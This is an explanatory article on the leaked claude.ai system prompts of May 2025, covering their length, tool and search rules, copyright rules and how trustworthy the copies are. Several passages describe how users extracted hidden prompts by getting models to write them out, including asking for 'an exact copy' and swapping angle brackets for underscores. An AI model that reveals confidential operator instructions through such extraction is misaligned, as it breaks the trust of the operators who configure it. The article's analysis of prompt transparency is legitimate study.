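# The leaked claude.ai system prompts of May 2025

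## What leaked in May 2025, and what was already public

Claude is the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, and also the name of the language models behind it. Every conversation on claude.ai and in the Claude apps starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions that tells the model how to behave and that the user does not see. Anthropic has published part of these instructions since August 2024. In May 2025 two users put much fuller versions on GitHub, a site where programmers share files. Ásgeir Thor Johnson posted the prompt of Claude 3.7 Sonnet early in the month, and the pseudonymous "Pliny the Liberator" posted the prompt of Claude 4 within days of its launch on 22 May. Later accounts often treat the two leaks as one, and the best-known figure, a length of 24,000 tokens, is now attributed to the Claude 4 prompt although it originally referred to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet prompt.

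### System prompts, tokens and the context window

A language model continues the text it receives, so a chatbot's operator can steer it by placing text, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. Drew Breunig, who blogs about AI, likens the system prompt to the "settings" of a program. It can set a tone or supply facts missing from the model's training data, such as today's date. It also introduces the tools, which are functions outside the model that the model can call, such as web search or a search of the user's files. The model can use a tool only if its input describes the tool and the exact format for calling it, and these descriptions tend to be long.

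Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's rule of thumb, which Dataconomy reported at the Claude 4 launch, is that a million tokens equal roughly 750,000 English words. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once. Claude 4 launched with a window of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. The system prompt, the user's messages, Claude's replies and any uploaded files all have to fit inside it.

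Anthropic also sells access to its models through an API, which lets a developer's own program send text to Claude and get text back. The claude.ai prompt is not used there. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* explains that the prompt gives Claude current information and encourages certain behaviours in the company's own apps, and that updates to it do not apply to the API. Developers write their own system prompts, as PromptHub's *An Analysis of the Claude 4 System Prompt* points out. This separation makes sense because much of the claude.ai prompt describes claude.ai itself, including a "thumbs down" button that a bank's customer-service bot would not have.

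In a small test of the difference, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was (*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, 2025). It answered that it was Claude, from Anthropic, but did not give the model's name. The claude.ai prompt includes that name. The leaks therefore exposed the configuration of one product, and developers who build on the same model start without any of it.

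### What Anthropic had published

Amanda Askell of Anthropic shared a version of Claude 3's prompt on X in March 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce*. Regular publication began on 26 August 2024, when her colleague Alex Albert announced that the company would log changes to the default prompts of claude.ai and the mobile apps. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* noted that he gave no reason. Willison (2024) recorded in *Anthropic Release Notes*, on the day of the announcement, that the first batch covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with each prompt dated 12 July 2024. Publishing the prompts was unusual because AI companies generally treated them as trade secrets, and OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

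Anthropic went on to publish a system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by 25 May it had published prompts for both Claude 4 models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Willison compared the two Claude 4 prompts and found that they differed only in the lines describing the model and in one full stop.

Much was already public by the time of each leak. The published text, which Anthropic calls the core system prompt, covers Claude's character and tone, requests it should refuse, and a few facts, such as the result of the 2024 US election. Some of the lines Breunig picked out of Johnson's file, on counting letters and trick versions of classic puzzles, had been in Anthropic's documentation since February.

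The tool instructions, which explain what each tool is and when and how Claude should use it, were missing. Breunig estimated that nearly 80 per cent of the Claude 3.7 prompt concerned tools.

The core prompt Anthropic published for Claude 4 also described a chat without web search. It instructs Claude to tell users that it "can't know either way" about events after January 2025. In the copy Pliny posted, the same paragraph instructs Claude to search the web. Anthropic's documentation now explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with search turned off. Someone who read only the official text in May 2025 would have misunderstood how claude.ai handled questions about recent news.

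### How the prompts came out

On 7 May 2025 Breunig wrote that Johnson had "convinced" Claude to give up its system prompt "a couple days ago", which puts the first leak at about 5 May. Getting a model to write out its own system prompt is usually called extraction. It is possible because the prompt sits in the context window as text, together with whatever the user types, and a model that can quote the user's last message can in principle quote the prompt too. An instruction not to reveal something is only another sentence in the same text. Johnson's file contains one such instruction, that Claude should not mention the rules for artifacts (the documents and small programs it makes in a panel beside the chat) unless they are directly relevant to the question.

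Johnson got the text by having Claude write it out, and he told Breunig of "various complications" in doing so. He posted several versions of the prompt, some tidied for human readers and one that he considered closest to the original, with notes on how to reproduce it. The extracted text ran to more than a thousand lines. *An In-Depth Look at Claude's System Prompt* (dzlab, 2025), a walk through the file dated 12 May, placed the familiar sentences about Claude's personality after the tools, from about line 979 onwards. It also warned that nobody had yet confirmed the leak.

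Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) announced Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May. Pliny's GitHub collection of leaked prompts, CL4R1T4S, had existed since 4 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *CL4R1T4S*. Its motto was "system prompt transparency for all", and it also covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and others. His Claude 4 file names the model as Sonnet 4 and gives the current date as Thursday, 22 May 2025, the day of the launch. On 25 May Willison published his annotated reading, which covered the official text first and then the tool instructions from Pliny's copy. He described that copy as "a few days" old, so Pliny posted it between 22 and 25 May.

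Breunig says plainly that the text Johnson leaked came from Claude itself, and none of these accounts describes a break-in at Anthropic. Pliny's method is less well documented, but the file in CL4R1T4S looks like it came from an ordinary chat. It has an actual date where Anthropic's published version has a placeholder, and the model would have been given that date in a conversation that day.

### How long the prompts were

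The figure of 24,000 tokens refers to the system prompt of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ActuIA's *A Leak Reveals the Entire System Prompt of Claude 3.7 Sonnet* gave it for that model, and it was in circulation by 17 May, five days before Claude 4 was released. It also falls between two estimates based on the size of Johnson's file. Breunig measured the file at 110 kilobytes and 16,739 words, more than seven times the word count of the prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. At three quarters of a word per token, the word count gives about 22,300 tokens. At four characters per token, a common rough conversion for English, the file size gives 27,500.

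Two figures for the length of the Claude 4 prompt disagree. In his comparison of the two prompts, Breunig put the newer one at about 23,000 tokens, "over 11%" of the context window, and called the two texts nearly identical. The Decoder's *Claude 4 can apparently follow a 60,000-character system prompt* described Pliny's file as over 60,000 characters long, which is closer to 15,000 tokens. Both figures could describe the same text only if a token averaged about 2.6 characters, far too few for English prose.

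| Copy | Size | Tokens | Share of a 200,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, Johnson's file | 16,739 words, 110 kB (Breunig) | 24,000 (ActuIA) | 12% |
| Claude 3.7, Pliny's file | 44 KiB | about 11,000 (estimate) | 5.5% |
| Claude 4, Breunig's count | not given | about 23,000 | 11.5% |
| Claude 4, Pliny's file, first version | about 54,000 characters | about 13,500 (estimate) | just under 7% |
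| Claude 4, Pliny's file in The Decoder | over 60,000 characters | about 15,000 (estimate) | 7.5% |

The estimates in the table assume four characters to the token.

The most likely explanation is that they describe different copies. Pliny's first Claude 4 file has 455 lines and lacks the formal tool definitions, the blocks of code-like text that specify each tool. Those definitions were the largest part of the Claude 3.7 prompt. Johnson's file for that prompt defined 14 tools, and the description of the Google Drive search alone was more than 1,700 words long. Leaving out that much text could explain a gap of 8,000 tokens. Breunig used Johnson's copy for Claude 3.7 and probably used his Claude 4 copy too. Pliny's copy of a Claude 3.7 prompt, CL4R1T4S's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 New*, is also less than half the size of Johnson's.

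Pliny's Claude 4 file also grew, as later revisions in CL4R1T4S added worked examples of searches. Willison quotes from such examples, so he was reading a fuller text than the one Pliny first posted. That would explain how some 54,000 characters became more than 60,000. The Chinese developer site Volcengine also carried a fuller copy of the Claude 4 prompt, dated 8 June 2025, whose citation rules cover Google Drive searches.

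If claude.ai describes the Google tools only to users who have connected them, that may explain some of the variation. It cannot explain all of it, because web search was evidently on in Pliny's chat and its formal definition is also missing from what Pliny posted. The variation can't be fully explained without Breunig's exact file, but about 23,000 tokens is the better figure for the whole Claude 4 prompt with its tools, and 15,000 for what Pliny posted.

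The difference between 23,000 and 24,000 tokens is not meaningful, because token counts depend on the software that splits the text. Token Pricing, a cost-comparison site that gives a count of 24,134 for "Claude Opus 4.x", says its method is approximate and that Anthropic's own count for such models would be about 35 per cent higher.

### Did the prompt use up people's messages?

Claude's free users had long complained of running into limits, and the leaked 3.7 prompt seemed to explain why. MKWriteshere (2025) argued in *Claude's Full System Prompt Leaked* that 24,000 hidden tokens used up the message allowance before the user typed anything. The piece includes no measurements and treats two limits that work differently as the same.

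The context window limits the length of a single chat. A prompt of 24,000 tokens leaves 176,000 of a 200,000-token window, enough for about 132,000 words. MKWriteshere describes free users who, after two messages, were warned that their chat was too long. A large attachment could cause that, but the system prompt alone could not unless free accounts had a far smaller window.

The argument is stronger for the other limit, which is on how many messages a user may send in a given period. A model retains nothing between turns, so it must process the prompt and the whole conversation again with each new message. Over ten messages, a 24,000-token prompt adds 240,000 tokens of processing. If Anthropic bases its message limits on computing costs, a shorter prompt would leave room for more messages.

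Prompt caching removes most of that cost. The system stores the results of processing a stretch of text and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, developers pay 25 per cent more than the normal input price to write to the cache and 10 per cent of the normal price to read from it. When the feature came out, the cache lasted five minutes and each use restarted the clock (Willison 2024, *Prompt caching with Claude*). On those terms, if no pause between the ten messages is longer than five minutes, the prompt costs as much as 30,000 ordinary tokens in the first message and 2,400 in each of the other nine. The total is 51,600 instead of 240,000, a saving of more than three quarters. Anthropic's own example, a ten-turn conversation with a long system prompt, shows a smaller saving of 53 per cent, but that figure covers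 the whole conversation, not just the prompt.

Sonnet 4 cost developers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 23,000-token prompt costs about 7 cents to process from scratch. Reading it from the cache costs 0.7 cents, roughly the same as generating a 350-word answer. If the cache expires after five minutes, a user who returns every 15 minutes would lose this saving, unless claude.ai shares one cached copy among many users, which it could do for any opening part of the prompt that is the same for everyone.

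These are developers' prices, and MKWriteshere gives no evidence of how claude.ai counts cached tokens against a free user's allowance. The prompt's length may well have reduced the number of messages users could send, but it is unproven as the main explanation for short limits and, given caching, unlikely. MKWriteshere's fallback argument, that the official prompts would be far too long even if the leak were fake, is weaker still, because those prompts are about a fifth as long as the 24,000-token leak. That is about 5,000 tokens, or 2.5 per cent of the context window.

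## What the unpublished instructions told Claude to do

Going by Breunig's figures, only about 3,400 words of Johnson's Claude 3.7 file covered anything other than tools, such as Claude's character and refusals. That was still longer than the entire prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT, which had 2,218 words.

### The parts of the Claude 3.7 prompt

Each of the 14 tool definitions gives the tool's name, a description in English and the inputs it accepts. The definition for web search is a few lines long and lists a single input, the search query. It labels its inputs "BraveSearchParams", which suggests the searches ran on the Brave search engine. The written search instructions for Claude 4 don't name an engine, though Willison believed it was still Brave.

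Breunig traced the definitions to servers built on MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools. These servers supply instructions for the model along with the tool, so he wondered why the prompt contained so many more tool instructions elsewhere. He concluded that Anthropic had followed ordinary program design, putting what any application would need to know about a tool in the definitions and what matters only on claude.ai in the rest of the prompt. Other applications can then use the same definitions unchanged. Nobody at Anthropic has confirmed this explanation, but it fits the way the text is divided.

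Other lines follow no visible plan. Five of them, about the Google tools, have no heading or section of their own. Under one of them, Claude should not guess a person's email address from a first name, because colleagues can share a first name. It should instead search the user's mail for the name and ask which address is right. Anthropic probably added this line after Claude had emailed, or nearly emailed, the wrong colleague.

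### When Claude 4 should search

The earliest leaked Claude 4 text is the file Pliny posted in *Create Claude_4.txt* under his GitHub name, elder-plinius (2025). Much of it concerns web search. Using Anthropic's token counter, Willison counted 6,471 tokens in the search instructions in his copy, more than a quarter of Breunig's total for the whole prompt.

The instructions sort every request into one of four categories, and the category sets how many times Claude may call a tool.

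| Category | What belongs in it | Tool calls | Examples from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | Facts that hardly change and that Claude knows well | 0 | The capital of France, a loop in Python |
| Answer, then offer to search | Figures that change yearly or more slowly, and familiar subjects that may have moved on | 0 at first | City populations, visa requirements |
| Single search | One fact that changes daily to monthly, or a term Claude does not know | 1 | The weather, yesterday's game, an exchange rate |
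| Research | Questions that need several sources, or both company data and the web | 2 to 20 | Mortgage rates at major banks, a market entry plan |

The instructions told Claude to use the fewest tool calls that would answer the question. When it was unsure whether to search, it was to answer first and then offer a search. For research queries, the number of calls rose with difficulty: two to four for a simple comparison, five to nine for an analysis of several sources, and ten or more for a report. Claude had to make at least five calls if the query used words such as "comprehensive", "analyze" or "deep dive". Willison took this as a tip for users, who can get a more thorough search by using those words.

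The upper limit is less clear. One passage has Claude stop at about 15 calls and answer with what it has, while the advice for a sample question about the revenues of NASDAQ 100 companies is to use 15 to 20. For a job needing a hundred or more sources, Claude should do what it can in under 20 calls and then point the user to a separate research button.

The prompt's decision tree alone would probably misclassify a request for "a deep dive on how our revenue compares with the industry". The tree sorts requests by whether the answer is stable, whether Claude knows the terms, and whether the information changes from month to month. A question about revenue that a company reports quarterly could pass all three tests and end up under "answer, then offer".

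Under the category descriptions, this question counts as research. The word "our" indicates company data, and questions that need both company data and the web belong in the research category, which requires at least three tool calls. The phrase "deep dive" raises the minimum to five. The file's research examples include nearly the same question, about fourth-quarter revenue and industry trends.

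Claude should then start with the internal tools, for instance by looking for the company's figures in Google Drive. If Drive is not connected, it should tell the user and suggest turning it on. It should search the web next, using queries of one to six words that start broad and never repeat, and open the full pages because search results show only snippets. It should prefer originals such as company filings to sites that summarise them. Two searches of Drive, two of the web and one opened page would make five calls, the minimum the rules allow. For the most complex research, the answer should have short headings and key facts in bold, although the core prompt requires reports in plain prose without much bold text.

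Willison also listed "current events" among the requests for which Claude should never search, with "what's the latest news" as the example. This contradicts the rest of the prompt, which repeatedly tells Claude to search immediately on time-sensitive topics and gives "major news stories today" as a model query. Pliny's first file has no such item in its never-search list. Willison was reading a fuller copy, so the line may have been in it, but if so it was most likely a mistake, either by Anthropic or in the extraction.

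A few search rules limit what Claude tells the user or looks for. Pliny's file gives the user's location as the Netherlands, and Claude should use it for local questions without a phrase like "based on your location data". If a user wants to identify someone in a picture, Claude must leave the person's name out of the search query. Claude must also avoid extremist sources, including archived copies on sites such as the Internet Archive, even for factual purposes, and users cannot override this rule.

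### One short quotation and no song lyrics

The copyright rules appear in the search instructions, labeled as a priority instruction. Claude may include only one quotation per answer, no matter how many sources it uses. The quotation must be shorter than 15 words and in quotation marks.

The instructions barred Claude from reproducing song lyrics in any form, whether exact, approximate or encoded, including in artifacts. Claude was to discuss the song instead. In an example in Willison's copy, a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" in an ice-and-princess design for a daughter's birthday party. The model answer declines to give the verse and offers an original poem about an ice princess. Anthropic did not publish these rules in 2025, but it added a long passage on lyrics to its published prompt in 2026, as Willison (2026) noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to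 reproduce song lyrics*.

Claude must also avoid long "displacive" summaries, presumably ones so full that nobody would need to open the original. It also may not piece together a protected text from several sources. These rules go further than a ban on copying. Copyright doesn't usually protect facts, but a good enough summary can still keep a reader from visiting the publisher's site.

The word limits do not quite agree:

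- An early line forbids reproducing chunks of 20 or more words.
- The main rule allows one quotation of fewer than 15.
- A closing reminder in Willison's copy forbids more than 15 words, then in the next sentence asks for under 15.
- The limit for summaries is 30 words, though it is unclear whether a longer summary is acceptable if it does not replace the source.

A 17-word quotation would satisfy the first line but break the second. The strictest limit should apply, since the prompt labels it a "strict rule". But another line in the same list, read literally, bans any copyrighted material, which would rule out even the one permitted quotation. The text looks as if several people added warnings at different times. The 20-word line also appears in almost the same words in the Claude 3.7 text in CL4R1T4S, so at least part of the text predates Claude 4.

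If a user asks whether a quotation or summary is fair use, the American legal exception for some unlicensed copying, the instructions tell Claude to give a general definition and explain that it cannot judge the case because it is not a lawyer. They also tell Claude never to apologise for infringement or admit to it, "even if accused by the user", and the stated reason is again that it is not a lawyer.

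That reason supports the ban on admitting infringement, since a chatbot's legal opinion is worth little and a false confession would help nobody. It is a weaker reason for the ban on apologies, because Claude could admit that it had quoted 40 words against its instructions without taking a view on the law. The rule suits a company that might have to defend Claude's output in court, although the prompt does not give that as its purpose.

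### Thinking, artifacts and styles

Claude 4 could pause to reason between tool calls, a feature called interleaved thinking. In Pliny's file it is switched on, with a maximum length of 16,000, presumably in tokens. After each tool result, Claude should consider whether to think before going on, and do so if in doubt. In the revenue example, Claude might notice at this point that the Drive figures cover a different year from the industry data, and search again.

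Most of the artifact rules concern what will run. Artifacts may not use browser storage, which lets a web page keep data after the user closes it, because it fails inside claude.ai. A to-do list made as an artifact therefore loses its contents when the session ends, unless the user copies the code and hosts it elsewhere. Code can use only a fixed list of libraries, which are packages for tasks such as drawing charts or reading spreadsheets, though Willison knew of one more that worked.

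Some rules are very specific, such as one that Claude must not use a particular capsule shape from the 3D graphics library Three.js, because it was added in a later version than the one available. Others concern taste. For marketing pages, Claude should consider whether the design would make someone "stop scrolling and say 'whoa'", and should lean towards animation and bold colour. This may explain why so many web pages made with Claude looked alike, but that is a guess.

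Styles are settings such as Concise or Formal that users can pick from a menu. Choosing one adds instructions to the conversation that the user cannot see. If the user then asks for something that conflicts with the style, Claude should follow the latest request. If the user seems frustrated, Claude should explain that a style is active and how to change it. The same passage appears in the Claude 3.7 text.

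### What changed from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4

The largest difference that Breunig listed between the two prompts was in search. Claude 3.7 had to answer most questions from its own knowledge and, where a search might help but wasn't obviously needed, "simply OFFER to search instead". Claude 4 had to search immediately for anything time-sensitive, and for current news it had to do so "without asking for permission", a phrase that Anthropic itself later published in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

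Claude 3.7 already had instructions to search when asked about events after its training data ended, and Claude 4 still offers a search for slow-changing figures. The default changed for the cases in between, so Breunig slightly oversimplifies when he says that the old Claude asked permission and the new one doesn't hesitate. He suggested that Anthropic had more confidence in its search tool, or that it saw more people using Claude as a search engine. He guessed that the second mattered more, but the prompt doesn't show whether he was right.

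He also wrongly described the prohibition on malicious code as new. The Claude 3.7 text in CL4R1T4S already forbids writing malware, ransomware and the like. The Claude 4 rule is stricter. Claude must also refuse to explain code that someone could misuse, even for education, and to work on files that look like malware, even when the request is harmless, such as making the code faster. Read literally, this stops Claude from helping security staff understand an attack on their own network. Breunig sympathised with whoever had to draft a rule that blocked help with malicious code without hindering ordinary programming.

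Another new line bans Claude from opening an answer by calling the question good, great, fascinating or anything else positive. Anthropic included both this line and the stricter code rule in its published Claude 4 prompts, so the leaks were needed only to learn about the changes to the tools.

The Claude 3.7 prompt required an artifact for "structured documents with multiple sections". The Claude 4 prompt replaced this with a list of things people keep and follow, including meal plans, workout routines and study guides. Breunig read the change as a response to what users were asking for. Claude 4 also had to use short variable names in code to save space in the context window, which he took as a sign that programmers were hitting its limit. The Claude 3.7 prompt allowed four-digit multiplication without a tool and treated five digits as borderline. The Claude 4 prompt added "You are more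 intelligent than you think" and allowed five-digit multiplication without a tool.

Several instructions given to Claude 3.7 are missing from Pliny's Claude 4 file. Claude 3.7 had to number each letter before giving a count, and to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, in case the user had altered the puzzle. It had to avoid clichéd imagery in poems. It also had to warn users that it might "hallucinate", or make things up, when it answered questions on very obscure subjects without finding support on the web.

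### Did training replace the missing instructions?

When Breunig first read the Claude 3.7 prompt, he suspected that its oddly specific lines were hotfixes, temporary repairs for known faults until Anthropic could train a better model. Claude 4 seemed to confirm this, because its prompt no longer had those lines, yet the model could still count the Rs in "strawberry". He concluded that Anthropic had "almost certainly" fixed the old faults through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. By that reasoning, the ban on flattery would be the next hotfix, since OpenAI's GPT-4o had become notorious for flattering its users only about a month earlier, too late for Anthropic to train Claude 4 against the same habit.

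Willison compared a system prompt to a set of warning signs, each probably there because somebody once did something very stupid. If the comparison holds, the instructions are a list of mistakes the model has made.

This idea is probably right for many of the lines, but it is inferred from changes in the text. Anthropic has not said why it removed the counting rule or added the one on flattery. Breunig's claim that all the Claude 3.7 hotfixes had gone is also too strong. One of his examples was the line stating that Donald Trump is president, which Claude 3.7 needed because its reliable knowledge stopped in October 2024. Claude 4's prompt still has the line, although that model's reliable knowledge extended to the end of January 2025, after the inauguration. Willison guessed that models had become so prone to denying Trump's claim to have won in 2020 that they needed a firm statement about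 2024. If so, Anthropic keeps some corrections even when the training data covers the facts.

Willison asked Sonnet 4 to count the Rs in "strawberry" both on claude.ai and through the API, where the claude.ai prompt is absent, and it was right both times. The new model did not need the instruction for that question, but "strawberry" is such a famous example that the model may not do as well on other words.

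He then tried Riley Goodside's altered version of a riddle. In the original, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "he's my son", although the surgeon is not the boy's father. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In Goodside's version, the surgeon is "emphatically male" and is the boy's father, so there is nothing to solve. Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the boy must have two fathers, both on claude.ai and through the API.

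This was the kind of trick the deleted puzzle instruction was meant to catch. Willison restored the instruction in his own system prompt, and Sonnet 4 still failed until he prompted it several more times. One riddle is a small sample, and he did not try it on Claude 3.7, but it shows that Anthropic could remove an instruction while the fault remained. Anthropic may have removed the line because it no longer helped.

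## How far the leaked text can be trusted

Johnson got his text from Claude's answers, and Pliny almost certainly did too. A language model asked for its instructions can copy them out, but it can also skip parts, tidy the layout or make up something plausible. The text is very probably Claude's real prompt, but Pliny's copy is incomplete, and the prompt itself described claude.ai incorrectly in at least one place.

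Writers who covered the Claude 4 file described it in different ways. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, called it "purported" in its newsletter item *Claude 4 Advances Code Generation*, then recommended it as an instructive look at how the prompt prepares the model to use tools. The Decoder called it "the full system prompt" without any caveat, and Willison called it "a full copy". Neither they nor Breunig quoted a confirmation or denial from Anthropic.

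### Is it really Claude's prompt?

Pliny's file opens with the core system prompt, and many paragraphs of it match what Anthropic published. A model making things up would not have produced the same sentences about the "thumbs down" button or refusals that sound "preachy and annoying", so Claude was copying, at least in that part. It would be odd if it had started inventing exactly where the published text ends, because nothing in the prompt marks which parts Anthropic has published.

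The match does not rule out a hoax, since anyone could have pasted the official text at the top of an invented file. But a hoaxer would have had to work fast, because the file was online on 22 May, the day Claude 4 launched. *Update Claude_4.txt* (Pliny, 2025) removed 20 lines from the file, which already had long rules on citations and artifacts. The edit is dated 00:34 on 23 May in a time zone three hours ahead of UTC, when it was still 22 May in London and the United States.

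The leaked text includes an instruction to search for current news "without asking for permission", a phrase Anthropic published only later, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is the best evidence that Pliny had real Anthropic text that was not yet public. A forger could have saved time by reworking the Claude 3.7 leak, which had been public for more than two weeks, but that would not explain the phrase. Because the phrase belongs to the core prompt, it is weaker evidence that the tool instructions are real.

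For passages that Anthropic had not published, the best evidence is a second copy. Breunig's *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions* (2025) quotes three such passages from Claude 4's prompt, on when to search, which documents belong in an artifact, and the use of short variable names in code. All three, about 80 words in total, appear word for word in Pliny's file. Chance is not a serious explanation, since even two invented versions with a 90% chance of agreeing on each word would agree on all 80 less than once in 4,000 tries.

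Breunig did not name the file he was quoting, but its length suggests it was Johnson's. *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, O'Reilly's republished version of Breunig's analysis, also refers readers to Johnson's GitHub collection to follow changes in the prompts. It is unclear whether Johnson obtained his Claude 4 text independently. If he started from Pliny's copy and added what was missing, the agreement shows only that he copied accurately. Eighty words are also a very small sample of a prompt this long.

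Johnson's *Claude 4.5 Sonnet*, a copy of the later model's prompt, is some further evidence that the leaked tool instructions are authentic. Its rules for citing search results are almost identical to those in Pliny's Claude 4 file, and its list of code libraries begins with the same seven names. The newer model's training data might have included the May leaks, but the model was not simply reproducing Pliny's copy, because its citation rules include details that Pliny's lacks.

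The usual test of an extraction is to repeat it. Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, described doing this in July 2025 with ChatGPT's new study mode. He tried several ways of getting the instructions, including a request for "an exact copy". Each gave the same text, so he thought he had the real prompt. His reasoning is sound, because models generate text partly at random. An invented prompt would tend to change with each attempt and with the wording of the request, so text that stays the same probably has a fixed source.

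That source might not be the system prompt. In the same month, a user got Grok 4 Heavy, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to print what looked like its instructions. Willison pointed out that it might have searched the web and found the prompt for the ordinary Grok 4. Repeating the request could then produce the same wrong text every time. Claude 4 could also search the web, but on launch day there was probably no leaked Claude 4 prompt to find, and the Claude 3.7 text has different search rules. Repeating the request also doesn't reveal a passage that the model omits every time.

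Another check is to ask the model about an odd detail from the leaked text. In August 2025 Tommy Hughes extracted a hidden prompt from OpenAI's GPT-5 that set "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison had been unable to confirm the text himself, so he asked GPT-5 for its oververbosity setting without mentioning the number. The answer was about 3 out of 10. The same approach would work on Claude. A user could ask in a new chat how many tool calls a "deep dive" needs and see whether the answer is at least five.

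Capturing the prompt before the model receives it would be better still. Willison did this with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which runs on the user's own computer. Anthropic probably adds the claude.ai prompt on its own servers, in which case users can't capture it this way. There is also no official text to compare with the leaked tool descriptions. Anthropic still did not publish tool descriptions in April 2026, and Willison got those for Claude Opus 4.7 by asking the model.

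### How complete and exact are the copies?

Johnson did not present his Claude 3.7 text as a perfect transcript. He called choosing how to share it "quite a headache", and his collection held many files of the same prompt for that reason. Anyone quoting "the leaked prompt" may be quoting a text that Johnson had cleaned up. Breunig reported the newest version in an update to an article that already contained his word count, so that count probably comes from an earlier version.

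Pliny's file lacks the formal tool definitions, so it was wrong to call it "full", but the mistake was natural for readers who didn't have a longer copy.

Tags, the labels in angle brackets that divide up the prompt, were also poorly reproduced. Under one rule in the file elder-plinius first posted, Claude is to wrap each claim from a search result in tags, "like so", but only a row of dots appears where the example should be. Johnson's Sonnet 4.5 file has the example, slightly garbled. Most likely, claude.ai treated the tags as real citation marks when Claude wrote them out, and hid them. Grok 4 Heavy seems to have had a similar problem, which one user avoided by telling the model to replace the angle brackets with underscores.

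Pliny also edited some tags after posting. His first version marked Claude's reasoning with a plain "thinking" tag. His next edit, titled *Update Claude_4.txt*, added a prefix, which Willison guessed was short for "Anthropic Markup Language", but put some of the tags in curly brackets. A later edit with the same title corrected one pair. The edits don't show whether he was restoring what Claude wrote or filling in what he believed belonged there. This matters to a developer who wants to copy the exact format, but hardly at all to someone reading the prompt to learn how Claude behaves.

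Where an official text exists, the wording is very close but not perfect:

- The published prompt has Claude avoid asking too many questions with the words "when it does, it tries to avoid". Pliny's copy drops the second "it".
- The published Sonnet 4 prompt has no full stop after the date, and Pliny's copy does.

Claude may have introduced these differences while copying, or claude.ai may have been using a slightly different text that day. Someone who simply pasted in the official page would probably have introduced neither, so the differences are mild evidence against a hoax.

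The order of the text is less reliable than the wording. The Claude 3.7 file in CL4R1T4S opens with facts about the 2024 election, under a heading for special cases. In Johnson's copy, the election facts are in the last part, after the tools. Either a person or Claude rearranged at least one copy, or claude.ai used different layouts at different times.

Some passages, such as the "Let It Go" example and the line against searching for current events, are in the copy Willison read but not in Pliny's first version. The song example fits the copyright rules around it, so there is little reason to doubt it. The line on current events contradicts the text around it, so it deserves much less trust.

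Other differences, such as the date and location in Pliny's text, are not errors. Johnson's Sonnet 4.5 file includes a statement that the user is "in a project", a claude.ai feature for grouping related chats. It also applies the citation rules to Google Drive searches, while Pliny's Claude 4 file mentions only web search. The prompt evidently varies with the user's settings and connected tools, so two accurate copies made on the same day could differ.

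### Where the prompt and the product differed

Even a perfect copy would show only what Anthropic told Claude, which was not always accurate. The clearest error is in the list of code libraries for artifacts, which ends with a line in capitals ruling out all others. Willison knew this was wrong because he had run artifacts that used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in a web browser, and had seen it in the security settings that control which outside code an artifact may load.

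Pyodide's absence from the list does not make the leak less likely to be genuine. Anthropic may have forgotten to update the list, or it may have left Pyodide out on purpose to keep Claude to libraries it handled well. The official text also has a mismatch, since the published Claude 4 prompts give January 2025 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge, while Anthropic's table comparing its models gave March 2025 as the end of the training data. Willison suspected that Anthropic chose the earlier date because a model that knows only part of the news from February and March might answer too confidently about those months.

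Other parts of the artifact instructions matched the product. Willison cited restrictions such as the one on browser storage as a reason he moved his own artifacts to another site. But the instructions were not a reliable guide to what claude.ai could do. Claude had little other information about this, so if a user asked whether an artifact could run Python, it might well have said no.

Claude may also fail to follow an instruction that is in the prompt. The Decoder found it strange that models often fail at short requests from users yet seem able to follow a prompt of 60,000 characters. The leaked file is not evidence that they can. When Willison gave Sonnet 4 the old instruction about altered puzzles again, it still got the altered surgeon riddle wrong. Claude could have failed to follow the copyright rules in the same way. To find out whether it kept its quotations under 15 words, someone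 would have to collect a few hundred answers based on web searches and count the words in each quotation.

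## Whether companies should publish the whole prompt

If Anthropic published its tool instructions, nobody would have to rely on copies that Claude had written out. Willison asked for this at the end of his May 2025 reading of the Claude 4 prompt, and hoped other companies would publish theirs too. Anthropic had not done so by late 2026. The case for publishing is good, mainly because secrecy protects very little, but a published prompt is useful only if the chatbot is running it.

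### What users would learn

Willison argues on practical grounds, calling system prompts "the missing manual" because they contain details that the official help pages leave out, such as which code libraries an artifact can use. A chatbot is a poor substitute for a manual because its training data is older than its newest features. When he asked Claude Opus 4.7 to list its tools in April 2026, it listed 23, including tools for weather, sports data, recipes and searching past chats. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) argued that the unpublished tool descriptions may matter more than the published prompt to anyone who wants to get the most out of Claude.

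A leaked manual also goes out of date without warning. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the prompts of two later models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The Fable 5 prompt still told Claude how many tool calls to make for easy and hard questions, but the 5.1 prompt told it to use as many as it needed "and no more". Someone still using search tips from the 2025 leak would have no official way to find out that the rules had changed.

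Instead of publishing the whole prompt, Anthropic could write a manual for people. A system prompt is written for a model, and it can be wrong, as the list of artifact libraries was. Claude Code's prompt already includes an instruction to check Anthropic's documentation when a user asks what it can do, and Willison wished that ChatGPT and claude.ai did the same. For most questions about features, documentation would be more useful than 23,000 tokens of instructions. But a manual would probably omit rules a company would rather not advertise, such as the 2025 rule against apologising for copyright infringement.

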